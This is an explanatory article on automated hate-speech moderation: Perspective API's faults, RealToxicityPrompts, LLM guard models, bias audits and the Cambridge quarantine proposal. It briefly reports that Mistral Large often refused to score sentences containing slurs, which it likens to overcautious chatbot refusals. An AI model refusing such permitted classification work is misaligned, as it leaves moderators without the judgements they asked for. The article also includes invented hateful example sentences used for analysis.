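Earlier comparisons on curated datasets had put academic detectors ahead. Tonneau and colleagues say the ranking reversed because Jigsaw designed Perspective for real comments and unfamiliar text, while academics tuned their detectors to particular datasets. A plausible explanation for the Nigerian exception is that the HateDay labellers' instructions drew partly on the definition used to train the Nigerian detector.

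Perspective beat its rivals but was still not accurate enough to remove posts by itself. Moderators who read the 1% of tweets scored highest by the best detector for each sample would find only 20–40% of the hate in most places. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, which for English alone means 5.1 million a day.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the silent retraining

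From 2020, researchers also used Perspective to test language models. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and split each one in half. A language model receives the first half of a sentence as a prompt and generates 25 continuations. Perspective scores each continuation, and those scoring above 0.5 count as toxic.

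GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. In the older GPT-2, blocking a list of bad words lowered the figure for harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. These models are long out of date, but the test became standard. Google used it on the language model described in *GLaM* (2021), and Vasserman told Tech Brew in 2023 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had used it too.

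Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on two samples of 100 texts. They agreed with it 88% of the time on text from the web but 80% on text written by GPT-2. Perspective was thus less reliable on the machine-written text it was now being used to score.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective's models from time to time and told users that it could not announce every update. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% drop, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way.

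The new scores may have been more accurate, since some of the old ones were surely false alarms. The researchers measured how much the scores had changed but did not test which version was more accurate. People were comparing scores from different versions, however, and this was misleading. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published worst-case score of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, they got 23.6%. A weaker method that scored 28% on the new version would have appeared to beat UDDIA's published result.

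The same thing happened in HELM, a Stanford project that ranks language models on many tests. Its toxicity ranking mixed scores from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from all 37 models, 24 of them changed rank, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

### One tool as filter and examiner

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. Some of the papers claimed to measure hate speech or political incivility but reported toxicity scores, which can be a poor substitute. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score for detecting incivility was at most 0.33 out of 1, whatever the threshold.

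Their most serious charge concerns the use of Perspective at both ends of a language model's development:

1. A developer scores a huge collection of web text and deletes whatever Perspective rates as toxic.
2. Perspective wrongly flags some harmless text, such as "I saw his ass yesterday", so the developer deletes that too.
3. A model trained on the remaining text sees less African American English and is less likely to write it.
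4. The developer tests the model with Perspective, which gives it a good score, partly because it avoids the phrases that Perspective misjudges.

At the last step the developer gets a reassuring number, but the test does not show what the filter wrongly removed. An independent test might show this, for example if speakers of the dialect rated the model's answers. Vasserman acknowledged that developers who filter out too much toxic text may also delete much of what people write about being gay or Muslim, and so produce a model that cannot discuss either.

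RealToxicityPrompts is also circular, though to a lesser extent. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective's scores to choose the prompts, to pick the non-toxic text for GPT-2's further training, and to measure the improvement. Some of the fall from 48% to 23% may therefore reflect GPT-2 adapting to Perspective's errors.

It is unknown how much damage the larger circle did. Hartmann and colleagues say their argument rests on qualitative evidence and that they did not measure the effect. The counts of 61 and 29 refer to papers, so they do not show how many models went through both steps. The mechanism is still convincing because separate studies support each step.

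### The end of the service

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool". Many moderators can now ask a general-purpose language model whether a post breaks a rule instead. Jigsaw stopped taking usage requests in February 2026 and is not directly helping customers move to another tool.

Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw made many of them easy to find. It published the "I am a gay man" failure, released training data and code, and ran a public competition on bias using about two million comments. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the volume of criticism does not prove Perspective was worse than closed tools that nobody can inspect. Their review and HateDay, both of which Tonneau worked on, report that Perspective performed poorly on real hate speech but better than the academic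 alternatives.

Some of Perspective's influence will outlast it. Detoxify, the open classifier that researchers ran on Grok's replies, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective and published the scores of 5.9 million texts so that others can compare new tools with it. They could record only the date of each request, because Jigsaw does not disclose which version of the model produces the scores. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling instructions. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody outside Google will be able to score new texts with Perspective after the end of December.

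## Language models as moderators

With Perspective about to close, platforms are turning to large language models to judge posts. The model reads each post together with the platform's written rule, known as a policy prompt.

### What the model reads and returns

Suppose a forum bans insults to people for their nationality but lets users quote such insults in order to criticise them. Someone writes, "My neighbour called Belgians vermin, so I've stopped lending him my ladder." The forum would handle this post in three steps:

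1. Its software combines the rule, the post and an instruction to answer in a fixed format.
2. The model reads all of this and predicts what text should come next. A good model would return "allowed" and, if the instruction asks for a reason, add that the writer quotes the insult to condemn it.
3. The software reads the verdict and publishes the post, removes it or sends it to a person.

General-purpose language models can moderate text. Several companies and institutes have also trained guard models, language models specialised in judging whether text is harmful. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes four moderation systems, which differ in how they represent the moderation rule and in what they output.

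| System | Rule it applies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 14 categories of hazard from MLCommons, an industry and academic group | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | A written policy supplied with the text | The probability that the text breaks the policy |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own categories, including hate and harassment | A score for each category |
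| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 13 kinds of harm learned in training | Yes-or-no answers without a category |

The software asks ShieldGemma whether a text breaks the policy, then calculates the probability of a violation from the scores the model gives "Yes" and "No" as the next word. In simplified form, if "Yes" has a raw score of 2 and "No" has 1, the probability is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 73%. As with any classifier, the operator still has to choose a threshold.

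### Comparison with a trained classifier

The main advantage of a policy prompt is that the rule is easy to change. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a trained classifier learns one labelling scheme, so a new rule may require new labelled posts and more training. With policy prompts, one model could serve a thousand Reddit communities that each have their own rules.

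Language models are slow and expensive to run. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had language models judge 10,000 posts 400 times each, or 4 million judgements in total. A model with 8 billion parameters took about 25 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a model with 70 billion parameters took up to 124 hours on two chips. At those speeds, the small model would need about 100 chips to process one day's tweets and retweets from 2022, some 375 million, within 24 hours. The large model would need nearly 1,000. The prompts did not include a platform's full rules, which can run to several pages and would slow the models down further. A typical trained classifier has a few hundred million parameters at most and needs far less computing.

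A platform can save money by running a cheap classifier first and giving the language model only the posts with the highest scores. Hateful posts that the classifier scores too low then never reach the language model. In the Twitter data from 2022, about half of the hateful tweets fell outside the top 3.2% of scores.

Language models can be nearly as consistent as classifiers, which give the same text the same score until they are retrained. When Chance and Chang put each question to five systems three times, three of the systems gave essentially identical reasons every time. But a language model's decisions depend on the prompt, and Chance and Chang cite earlier work in which changes to capitalisation and punctuation altered performance. A moderator who tidies up the wording of a rule may therefore change some decisions unintentionally.

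### What Meta has put into use

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI and less on outside contractors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company had recently begun testing tools built on large language models. According to a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta will deploy the new systems over the next few years, once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". People will still guide the process, while the software takes over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy the systems.

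The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) lists improvements in spotting scams, celebrity impersonators and adult sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. Success is harder to establish for hate speech because trained labellers often disagree about whether a post is hateful, whereas whether a celebrity account is fake does not depend on who reviews it.

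Less is publicly known about other platforms. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, found that most of them use ready-made language models instead of building their own. It warns that a few models therefore shape public debate with almost no democratic accountability.

The Oversight Board's four co-chairs responded to Meta's announcement within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw potential for fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations to users and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. They also hoped the change would spare human reviewers some of the worst material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they worried that language models would decide what people may say without human rights necessarily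 being at the core. They asked Meta to run regular audits, publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and accept independent oversight. The board has an interest in the request for oversight because it offered to provide it, but outsiders do need published results to check Meta's claims of better performance.

In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that users can read a platform's published hate speech policy and still be unable to predict how a language model will enforce it. They use a distinction from legal theory between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 mph is a rule, because drivers know in advance what will break it. A ban on driving at an "unreasonable speed" is a standard, because someone has to weigh the circumstances afterwards. For years Facebook made its hate speech policy more like a rule, although Meta relaxed parts of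 it in January 2025. Keydar and colleagues argue that a language model enforces the policy more like a standard, by applying what amount to millions of tiny unwritten rules.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

If most platforms use off-the-shelf models, the differences between those models matter. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of more than 50 hostile phrases, often adding a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so any difference in a system's average score between two groups comes from the group's name.

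These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that six of the systems gave to identical attacks on two groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Scores in the same row can be compared directly because they come from one system, but scores in the same column come from different systems, and 0.6 from one does not necessarily mean the same as 0.6 from another. OpenAI's moderation service gave attacks on Christians almost twice the average score it gave the same attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's gave both nearly the same score.

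Part of this difference is defensible. Most definitions of hate speech treat religion, but not being "woke", as a protected characteristic. Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82 and attacks on interest groups, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.50. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see what each model would classify as hate speech without one. A platform that stated which groups its rule protects might get more uniform verdicts.

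The systems also differed in how they turned scores into verdicts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged sentences that scored above roughly 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above 0.629, regardless of the group. The general-purpose models had no fixed cut-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing certain slurs, even at very low scores, while Mistral Large flagged anti-Black slurs only when the score was above 0.6. Mistral Large also often declined to score sentences with slurs at all, much as a cautious chatbot refuses a harmless request that contains an alarming word.

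The systems also disagreed about friendly sentences. Mistral's moderation service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high score as a false positive, but many platforms would want to know about praise for the Klan, so Mistral's score is at least defensible. When a sentence called a group "great people" but referred to it with an anti-Black slur, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Neither set of scores is clearly right if we don't know who is speaking.

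### Political personas and safety training

A platform's instructions can also shift a model's judgments in ways that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. Civelli and colleagues at the University of Queensland had six open models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 imaginary people, using a short description of each persona. For each model, they kept 400 of the most extreme personas. The models then judged hateful and harmless posts while playing those personas.

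Overall accuracy barely moved. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, it was 78.9% with authoritarian right-wing personas and 77.9% with libertarian left-wing ones. But the balance of errors changed:

| Persona | Share of posts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 83.5% | 49.5% |

Out of 10,000 posts, the left-wing personas would flag about 520 more than the right-wing ones. By these figures, roughly 200 of the extra posts would be hateful and 300 would not. The effect is similar to lowering the threshold for flagging a post, though nobody has chosen to lower it.

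The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) reports that left-wing personas were more sensitive to hatred of the left, and right-wing personas to hatred of the right. In larger models, the personas grouped more tightly by ideology. Every post in that part of the study was hateful, so it didn't test whose harmless posts the personas would wrongly flag.

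The study deliberately used the most extreme personas, which no sensible platform would give its moderation model. A political slant in the policy prompt is a more realistic danger. Grok's answers shifted to the right when xAI edited its system prompt, and an operator could bias a moderation model the same way, by accident or on purpose. An operator who checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the bias.

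Safety training may help language models judge hate speech. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that models with more safety training reached 69.0% on a strict measure of accuracy, against 64.1% for "uncensored" models, which have had little of this training and which some people argue would be more objective. Political personas also influenced the models with more safety training less. However, the 2025 preprint reported 78.7% for those models, so the published gap is only a third of the original one. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also now warn against crediting safety training alone, because they compared models as people deploy them. All the models had trouble with irony, performed unevenly across target groups and were overconfident.

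### One slur under two policies

Reclaimed slurs are hard to cover in a written policy because the same word can express hatred or affection. For example, a Black woman might post a photograph of her brother in a graduation gown, with a caption that calls him by the friendly form of an anti-Black slur and says how proud she is.

Llama Guard 3's policy defines hateful content as content that demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. The caption praises her brother, so a careful reader would rate it safe. The policy supplied with ShieldGemma is less clear. It forbids content that targets people's identity, including racial slurs, but permits positive references to a protected group. The caption contains a racial slur but is positive about a Black man. As Chance and Chang describe it, the policy does not specify which rule takes priority, so the model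 has to decide.

People find such cases difficult too. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* describes an Instagram post that displayed homophobic slurs used against LGBTQI+ Arabs but was not intended to incite hatred against them. Meta removed the post, and the Oversight Board overturned the removal after long debate.

Chance and Chang tested the four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts. A third of the posts contained an anti-Black slur, a third a homophobic one and a third a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote they classified about 59% of the uses as reclaimed.

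A program that answered "reclaimed" every time would therefore be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only with a longer prompt that defined the terms. The paper describes the moderation service as returning scores, yet also reports labels and written reasons from it, so the service's results are hard to interpret. Agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the anti-Black one, where almost every system did worse than chance. Neither general-purpose nor specialised models were better as a class.

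Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and homophobic slurs, despite a policy that should allow them. It nearly always gave "hate" as the category, whether the use was friendly or hostile. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it to catch harmful requests to chatbots, and this result is weak evidence of how well it does that, but a platform that used it to filter posts would block reclaimed uses of these words.

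Some of the disagreement may arise because the community members and the models answered different questions. The community members judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, but models given the basic prompt did not have this information. A model that assumed the caption came from a hostile stranger could reasonably call it derogatory.

### What the definitions changed

The argument for policy prompts is that moderators could correct errors by writing better rules. Chance and Chang tested this by giving six of the systems more guidance. They gave five of them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For ShieldGemma, they added a sentence to the policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation.

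The F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed verdicts were more often wrong than right.

ShieldGemma's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because the extra sentence made it more lenient overall. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the sentence had some of the intended effect. But it also made ShieldGemma more likely to miss real abuse, as raising the threshold would have done.

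Chance and Chang conclude that adding definitions to the prompt changes how models justify a decision more than how they make it. With the basic prompt, the models mentioned features of the posts, such as emoji and hashtags. With the definitions, they repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", for all three slurs. "Reclamatory" became the most distinctive term in their explanations of why uses of the anti-Black slur were derogatory.

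That conclusion is partly right. Changes in vocabulary and changes in verdicts have no common scale, so "more" is hard to establish, and a gain of 0.27 in F1 is substantial. The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, which may account for some of the gain that the paper attributes to the definitions. The evidence about reasons is more convincing, and it is relevant to the Oversight Board's hope for better explanations. A user whose post is removed may receive a fluent explanation that repeats the platform's rule but reveals little about why the model applied it.

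Chance and Chang also argue that systems with visible policies are easier to correct, and they give Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as examples of systems that nobody can steer through the prompt. That description fits WildGuard better than Llama Guard. Mazzoni and Failla note that Llama Guard's design puts its categories in the prompt, so an operator could try rewriting them. Chance and Chang tested Llama Guard in only one form.

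### Information about the author and past decisions

A definition of reclaimed use cannot help much if the model does not know who is speaking. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Thomas Davidson (2025) gave models a hate speech policy and showed them simulated social media posts. He varied the slurs, the author's apparent identity and other details independently so that he could measure the effect of each. He then compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people.

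The larger and more advanced models took context into account and came close to human judgement, but demographic and lexical biases were pervasive. In related work, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* found that GPT-4o considered the post author's race when deciding whether a reclaimed slur broke the policy.

Davidson's results are compatible with Chance and Chang's. GPT-4o did poorly on reclaimed slurs when given only the text, but when it was also shown who had posted them, it behaved much as people do. A model told that the author of the graduation caption was Black would have good reason to allow it.

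But supplying that information creates other problems. A platform often does not know its users' race or sexual orientation, and many users would object to software that guessed it from their photographs. A hostile user could also pose as a member of the group. A less intrusive option is to show the model the surrounding conversation or the user's earlier posts.

Moderators can also add past decisions to the prompt. Mazzoni and Failla tried this with two System One Models, a new type of model that takes written rules as input and returns a choice or a probability instead of prose. For each new post, their software found the five most similar earlier posts and showed the model how people had judged them. One model, Jev, generally got better at picking the rule that a post had broken. The other, Laya, often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling which ones broke the rules,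 similar to what happened with ShieldGemma. None of the tests focused on reclaimed slurs, so it is unknown whether past decisions would help there.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have replaced most of the models in these audits. Fasching and Lelkes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Chance and Chang also used GPT-4o, and the Queensland team used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and would probably interpret irony and quotation better, so platforms should not expect the error rates above from them.

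A more recent test suggests that one weakness outlasted those models. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though stronger models have since overtaken both. They asked whether a model applies the particular rule it receives or simply reacts to how bad a post seems. Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the difference, as three invented posts show:

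| Post | Breaks a rule against foul language | Breaks a rule against hostile intent |
|---|---|---|
| A string of obscenities telling Belgians to get out | Yes | Yes |
| A string of obscenities celebrating a goal | Yes | No |
| "Belgian families would be wise to leave before winter" | No | Yes |

A model that flags all three posts under both rules is right two times out of three on each rule. But it gets both answers right only for the first post, because it does not distinguish between the rules.

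Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on four collections of text. On one collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the comments that broke a rule about offensive wording, but flagged so many others that its overall accuracy was 63%. Under a rule about the author's hostile intent, it caught only 33% of violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25%. With the collection's original labels, which combine several kinds of harm, both models caught 92% of the unsafe comments. Both did much better under the intent rule on a dataset from OpenAI, where GPT-5.2 caught 90% of violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 80%.

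Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text for features such as offensive wording and approval of harm, and a formula turned the scores into the "correct" answers. These answers matched labels adapted from OpenAI's dataset 86% of the time for wording and 75% for intent. Even so, a model that gives too much weight to wording and too little to intent would make the mistakes that matter for hate speech, such as removing the sister's caption and leaving up the advice to Belgian families.

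Chance and Chang recommend that platforms automate only decisions that do not depend on who is speaking, and send the rest to people. ECNL sees the most promise in using language models to help reviewers, sort difficult cases and speed up appeals. Either plan needs a way to pick out the difficult posts. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's evidence suggests that a model's statement of confidence is a poor guide, although Jev's numerical confidence was useful for this in several of Mazzoni and Failla's tests. For reclaimed slurs, a plain word list would be enough if a match sent the post to a reviewer instead of deleting it. The reviewers would need to know the community, and they would still disagree about some posts, as the community members did about the 300.

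## The Cambridge proposal to quarantine hate speech

In 2019 Stefanie Ullmann, a linguist, and Marcus Tomalin, an engineer, both at the University of Cambridge, proposed "quarantining" hate speech, a term they took from the way email systems hold suspected viruses. The platform would hold back a suspect post, warn the recipient and let that person decide what happens to it. Platforms usually send difficult posts that a moderation model cannot resolve to a reviewer who has never met the people involved.

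### Too little, too late

At the time, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube mostly waited for users to complain. On Facebook, about 15,000 moderators checked each reported post against the company's policy and decided whether to remove it. Ullmann and Tomalin call this approach "Too Little Too Late", because by the time a moderator acts, the target and other users have read the post, and the moderator has had to read it too. Their example is Gus Kenworthy, an American skier whose YouTube channel filled with homophobic slurs after he came out as gay in 2015.

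Ullmann and Tomalin draw on two philosophers. One is Luciano Floridi, who holds that ethics should centre on the "patient", meaning whoever an action affects. On this view, the effect on that person matters at least as much as how the agent came to act. A platform could follow its complaints procedure perfectly and still fail by this standard, because the harm happens before the procedure starts.

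The other philosopher is Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished positive from negative liberty. In Ullmann and Tomalin's version, senders keep their positive liberty because they can write what they like, and recipients gain negative liberty because they can choose which messages to receive. Berlin used the terms almost the other way round: negative liberty was freedom from other people's interference, which is what a sender wants, and positive liberty was being one's own master, which is closer to what the recipient gains. The mix-up does little to weaken the argument, which only requires that both people have a freedom worth protecting.

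The pair also considered a milder remedy, disguising offensive words with asterisks or striking them out. This does not work on a homophobic tweet in which the comedian Kevin Hart imagined breaking a doll's house over his son's head and telling him "stop that's gay", because no single word in it is a slur.

### How the email analogy works

The model for quarantining is Exchange Online Protection, Microsoft's filter for spam and malicious software. The filter scores each incoming message, and an administrator can tell it to hold anything that scores, say, five or more. Held messages go to a central quarantine, and the system deletes them after 15 days. Ullmann and Tomalin adapt this to social media:

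1. Someone submits a post, and a classifier scores it before it appears.
2. If the classifier does not rate it as hate speech, the platform publishes it straight away.
3. If the classifier does, the platform holds the post and sends the recipient an alert with the sender's name and the suspected kind of hatred.
4. The recipient decides whether to read the post and, after reading it, whether to let it appear.

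They argue that the analogy between hate speech and computer viruses is closer than it seems, because bots write some of the hate speech online. It is weaker in other ways. Some people want to read hate speech, while hardly anyone wants a virus, and a public post has an audience that an email lacks.

The proposal also has no equivalent of the 15-day limit. The paper says that posts are held for "a finite period", but doesn't specify how long that is or what happens if the recipient never answers. If the platform deleted unanswered posts, comments that the classifier had wrongly flagged could be lost because the recipient was on holiday. If it published them, harassers could get their posts through by waiting for the period to end.

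Reddit had already introduced what it called a quarantine in 2015, but it could cover entire communities, and a human administrator decided whether to lift it. Copland (2020), in *Reddit quarantined*, studied its use on r/TheRedPill and r/Braincels and argued that it successfully cordoned off both communities. That is encouraging for isolating a community, but it provides little evidence about whether individual recipients can isolate hate speech one post at a time.

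### One comment under three versions

Ullmann and Tomalin describe three versions of quarantining, which differ in how much friction they create and for whom. Friction is anything that slows a user down, such as a pop-up window or a form. Designers usually try to remove it, but quarantining creates it deliberately.

Suppose a Belgian baker posts a video about waffles, and a stranger comments, "Belgians are vermin. Shut her shop." The classifier flags the comment.

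In the bipartite version, the stranger and the baker both get an alert, and the comment appears only if both consent. The stranger clicks "yes". If the baker refuses, nobody else sees the comment. If she consents, perhaps because she wants her customers to know what she puts up with, it appears to everyone without a warning.

The multipartite version starts the same way, but if the baker consents, every other reader gets an alert in place of the comment and has to agree before seeing it.

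In the elective version, users choose in their settings which kinds of hate speech to be warned about, such as racist, sexist or homophobic posts, or all of them. A Belgian customer who chose full protection gets an alert, while one who chose none sees the comment as usual. The paper leaves open whether the baker could still hide the comment from everybody or only from herself.

| Version | Who gets an alert | Who must consent | Who bears the friction |
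|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartite | Sender and recipient | Both, before the post appears | Sender and recipient, though other readers wait for the post |
| Multipartite | Sender, recipient and every reader | Sender and recipient for the post to appear, then each reader for their own view | Everyone |
| Elective | Users who have asked for protection from that kind of hate | Each of those users, at least for their own view | Those users, by choice |

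The alerts may also deter senders, since someone who posts hatred all day would have to deal with one every time. The title of Tomalin's magazine article, *Are you sure you want to post it?*, comes from the question the sender would see.

### The Hate O'Meter and the app

The recipient's alert includes a dial called the Hate O'Meter. In the paper's mock-up, a user named White Dragon has sent a comment that may be homophobic, and the dial shows how harmful it is, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely harmful). Ullmann and Tomalin say the classifier's confidence score can easily supply this number.

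A confidence score measures how likely a post is to be hate speech, not how severe it is. The University of Cambridge's December 2019 press release, *Online hate speech could be contained like a computer virus, say researchers*, describes the score as a likelihood in one place and as severity in another, and suggests that users could adjust the system like a sensitivity dial. A user who asked to be warned only about the worst posts would instead get warnings about the posts the system was most confident were hate speech.

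In *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of the field, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2020) welcomed the proposal to quarantine hate speech as a middle way between permanent removal and no moderation. They suggested that the alert show estimated severity and the classifier's confidence separately, along with the sender's history of abuse. A platform would then need a second model trained to estimate severity. That is feasible, since the survey describes a labelling scheme in which people compare posts and choose the worse one.

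Nicholas Foong, a fourth-year engineering student supervised by Tomalin, built the prototype promised in the press release for early 2020. CRASSH, the Cambridge research centre that housed the project, announced it during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Android app blurs offensive posts in a simulated social media feed until the user chooses to read them. It takes up 9 megabytes and works offline, so a phone could check private messages without sending them to a company.

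Foong said that his detector could identify "up to 91% of offensive posts". This figure doesn't account for false alarms, so a program that blurred every post would score 100%. The app also demonstrated only the reader's side of the proposal. It did not test the most contentious part, because nobody has to consent before a post appears to other people. The app seems to have gone no further than this demonstration.

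### What "60% accuracy" measured

Quarantining depends on the classifier, and Ullmann and Tomalin acknowledged that classifiers were not yet good enough. They cited a system that correctly identified 91% of offensive tweets but only 60% of hate speech, which they called "only slightly better than random chance". The press release described this as "60% accuracy" and added that Tomalin's laboratory had since reached 80%.

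Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) introduced the system in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms, and had crowdworkers sort 24,802 of the resulting tweets into three categories. The crowdworkers labelled about 5% as hate speech, 76% as offensive but not hateful, and 17% as neither. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the three apart.

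For the hate category, Davidson and colleagues report a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.44. The "60% accuracy" therefore appears to be recall, not accuracy. Comparing it with a coin toss is misleading, because a coin toss finds half the hateful tweets only by flagging half of all tweets. These are the approximate results for 1,000 tweets, of which 50 are hateful:

| Method | Tweets flagged as hate | Correctly flagged | Hateful tweets missed |
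|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' classifier | 69 | 30 | 20 |
| Tossing a coin for each tweet | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Picking 69 tweets at random | 69 | 3 | 47 |

The classifier was about nine times better than chance at identifying hate speech, so Ullmann and Tomalin understated how well the technology worked. But they also omitted its precision, which matters more to someone receiving alerts. More than half of the tweets it flagged as hate speech were not hateful, though most of those were offensive, so some recipients might have been glad of the warning anyway.

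The 80% figure is harder to interpret because the press release does not say what it measures. If it is ordinary accuracy, it could be a poor result, since a program that never flagged anything as hate would be 95% accurate on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset.

Even the 2017 figures may overstate how well the classifier would work on a real feed. Davidson and colleagues trained their final model on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. If the published figures come from that run, they are higher than the model would achieve on new tweets. Every tweet in the dataset also contained a term from the list, whereas a real feed includes hatred expressed in ordinary words, which the classifier tended to miss.

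The labels would be a problem especially for the elective version. Crowdworkers usually counted racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but treated sexist ones as merely offensive, and the classifier learned to do the same. A woman who asked for protection from sexist hate speech would get few alerts from such a system, even if it scored well.

### When the sender and the recipient agree

The plan works best when the recipient is also the target. Ullmann and Tomalin themselves describe two cases in which the target is someone else. In one, a neo-Nazi posts antisemitic abuse on his own feed, so he consents as both sender and recipient. In the other, he posts it on the feed of a fellow neo-Nazi, who welcomes it. In both cases, the bipartite version would show the abuse to every visitor without giving the Jews it insults any say.

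Their answer is to use the multipartite or elective version, so that visitors can get a warning before they see anything. They compare this to parental locks on streaming services. A parent could set a child's level of protection and enter a password to view a held post. Tomalin made a similar concession in the magazine Cambridge Catalyst, recommending alerts for other readers because a sender and recipient may share offensive views.

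A warning protects a Jewish visitor from coming across antisemitic abuse unprepared, but much of the danger comes from what people do after choosing to read it. If a post persuades one of them to threaten a synagogue, the warning has given the congregation no way to avoid that harm. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defends hate speech bans in response to critics such as Ronald Dworkin, also objects that hate speech damages a group's standing in society. Members of the group can suffer this harm without reading the speech themselves.

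The comparison with malware counts against the proposal when neo-Nazis consent to receive each other's hateful posts. A network administrator would not release a virus even if the sender and the recipient both wanted it, because it could spread to other people's computers. Ullmann and Tomalin do let users ask the platform to remove a post after it has appeared, but that remedy is the same complaints system they criticise for acting too late.

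A similar problem arises when the recipient is merely indifferent. If the baker were Danish and the stranger had insulted her Belgian customers, she would be deciding for them whether the insult appeared on her page.

### Harmless posts in quarantine

Mistakenly quarantining a post does less harm than mistakenly deleting it, but it still delays the conversation. Kiritchenko and colleagues point out that checking posts before publication can cause long delays, which frustrate users and disrupt conversations. They were writing about human moderators, who work in shifts. A quarantined post has to wait for its recipient, who may be asleep, and a reply to breaking news is of little use by the next morning.

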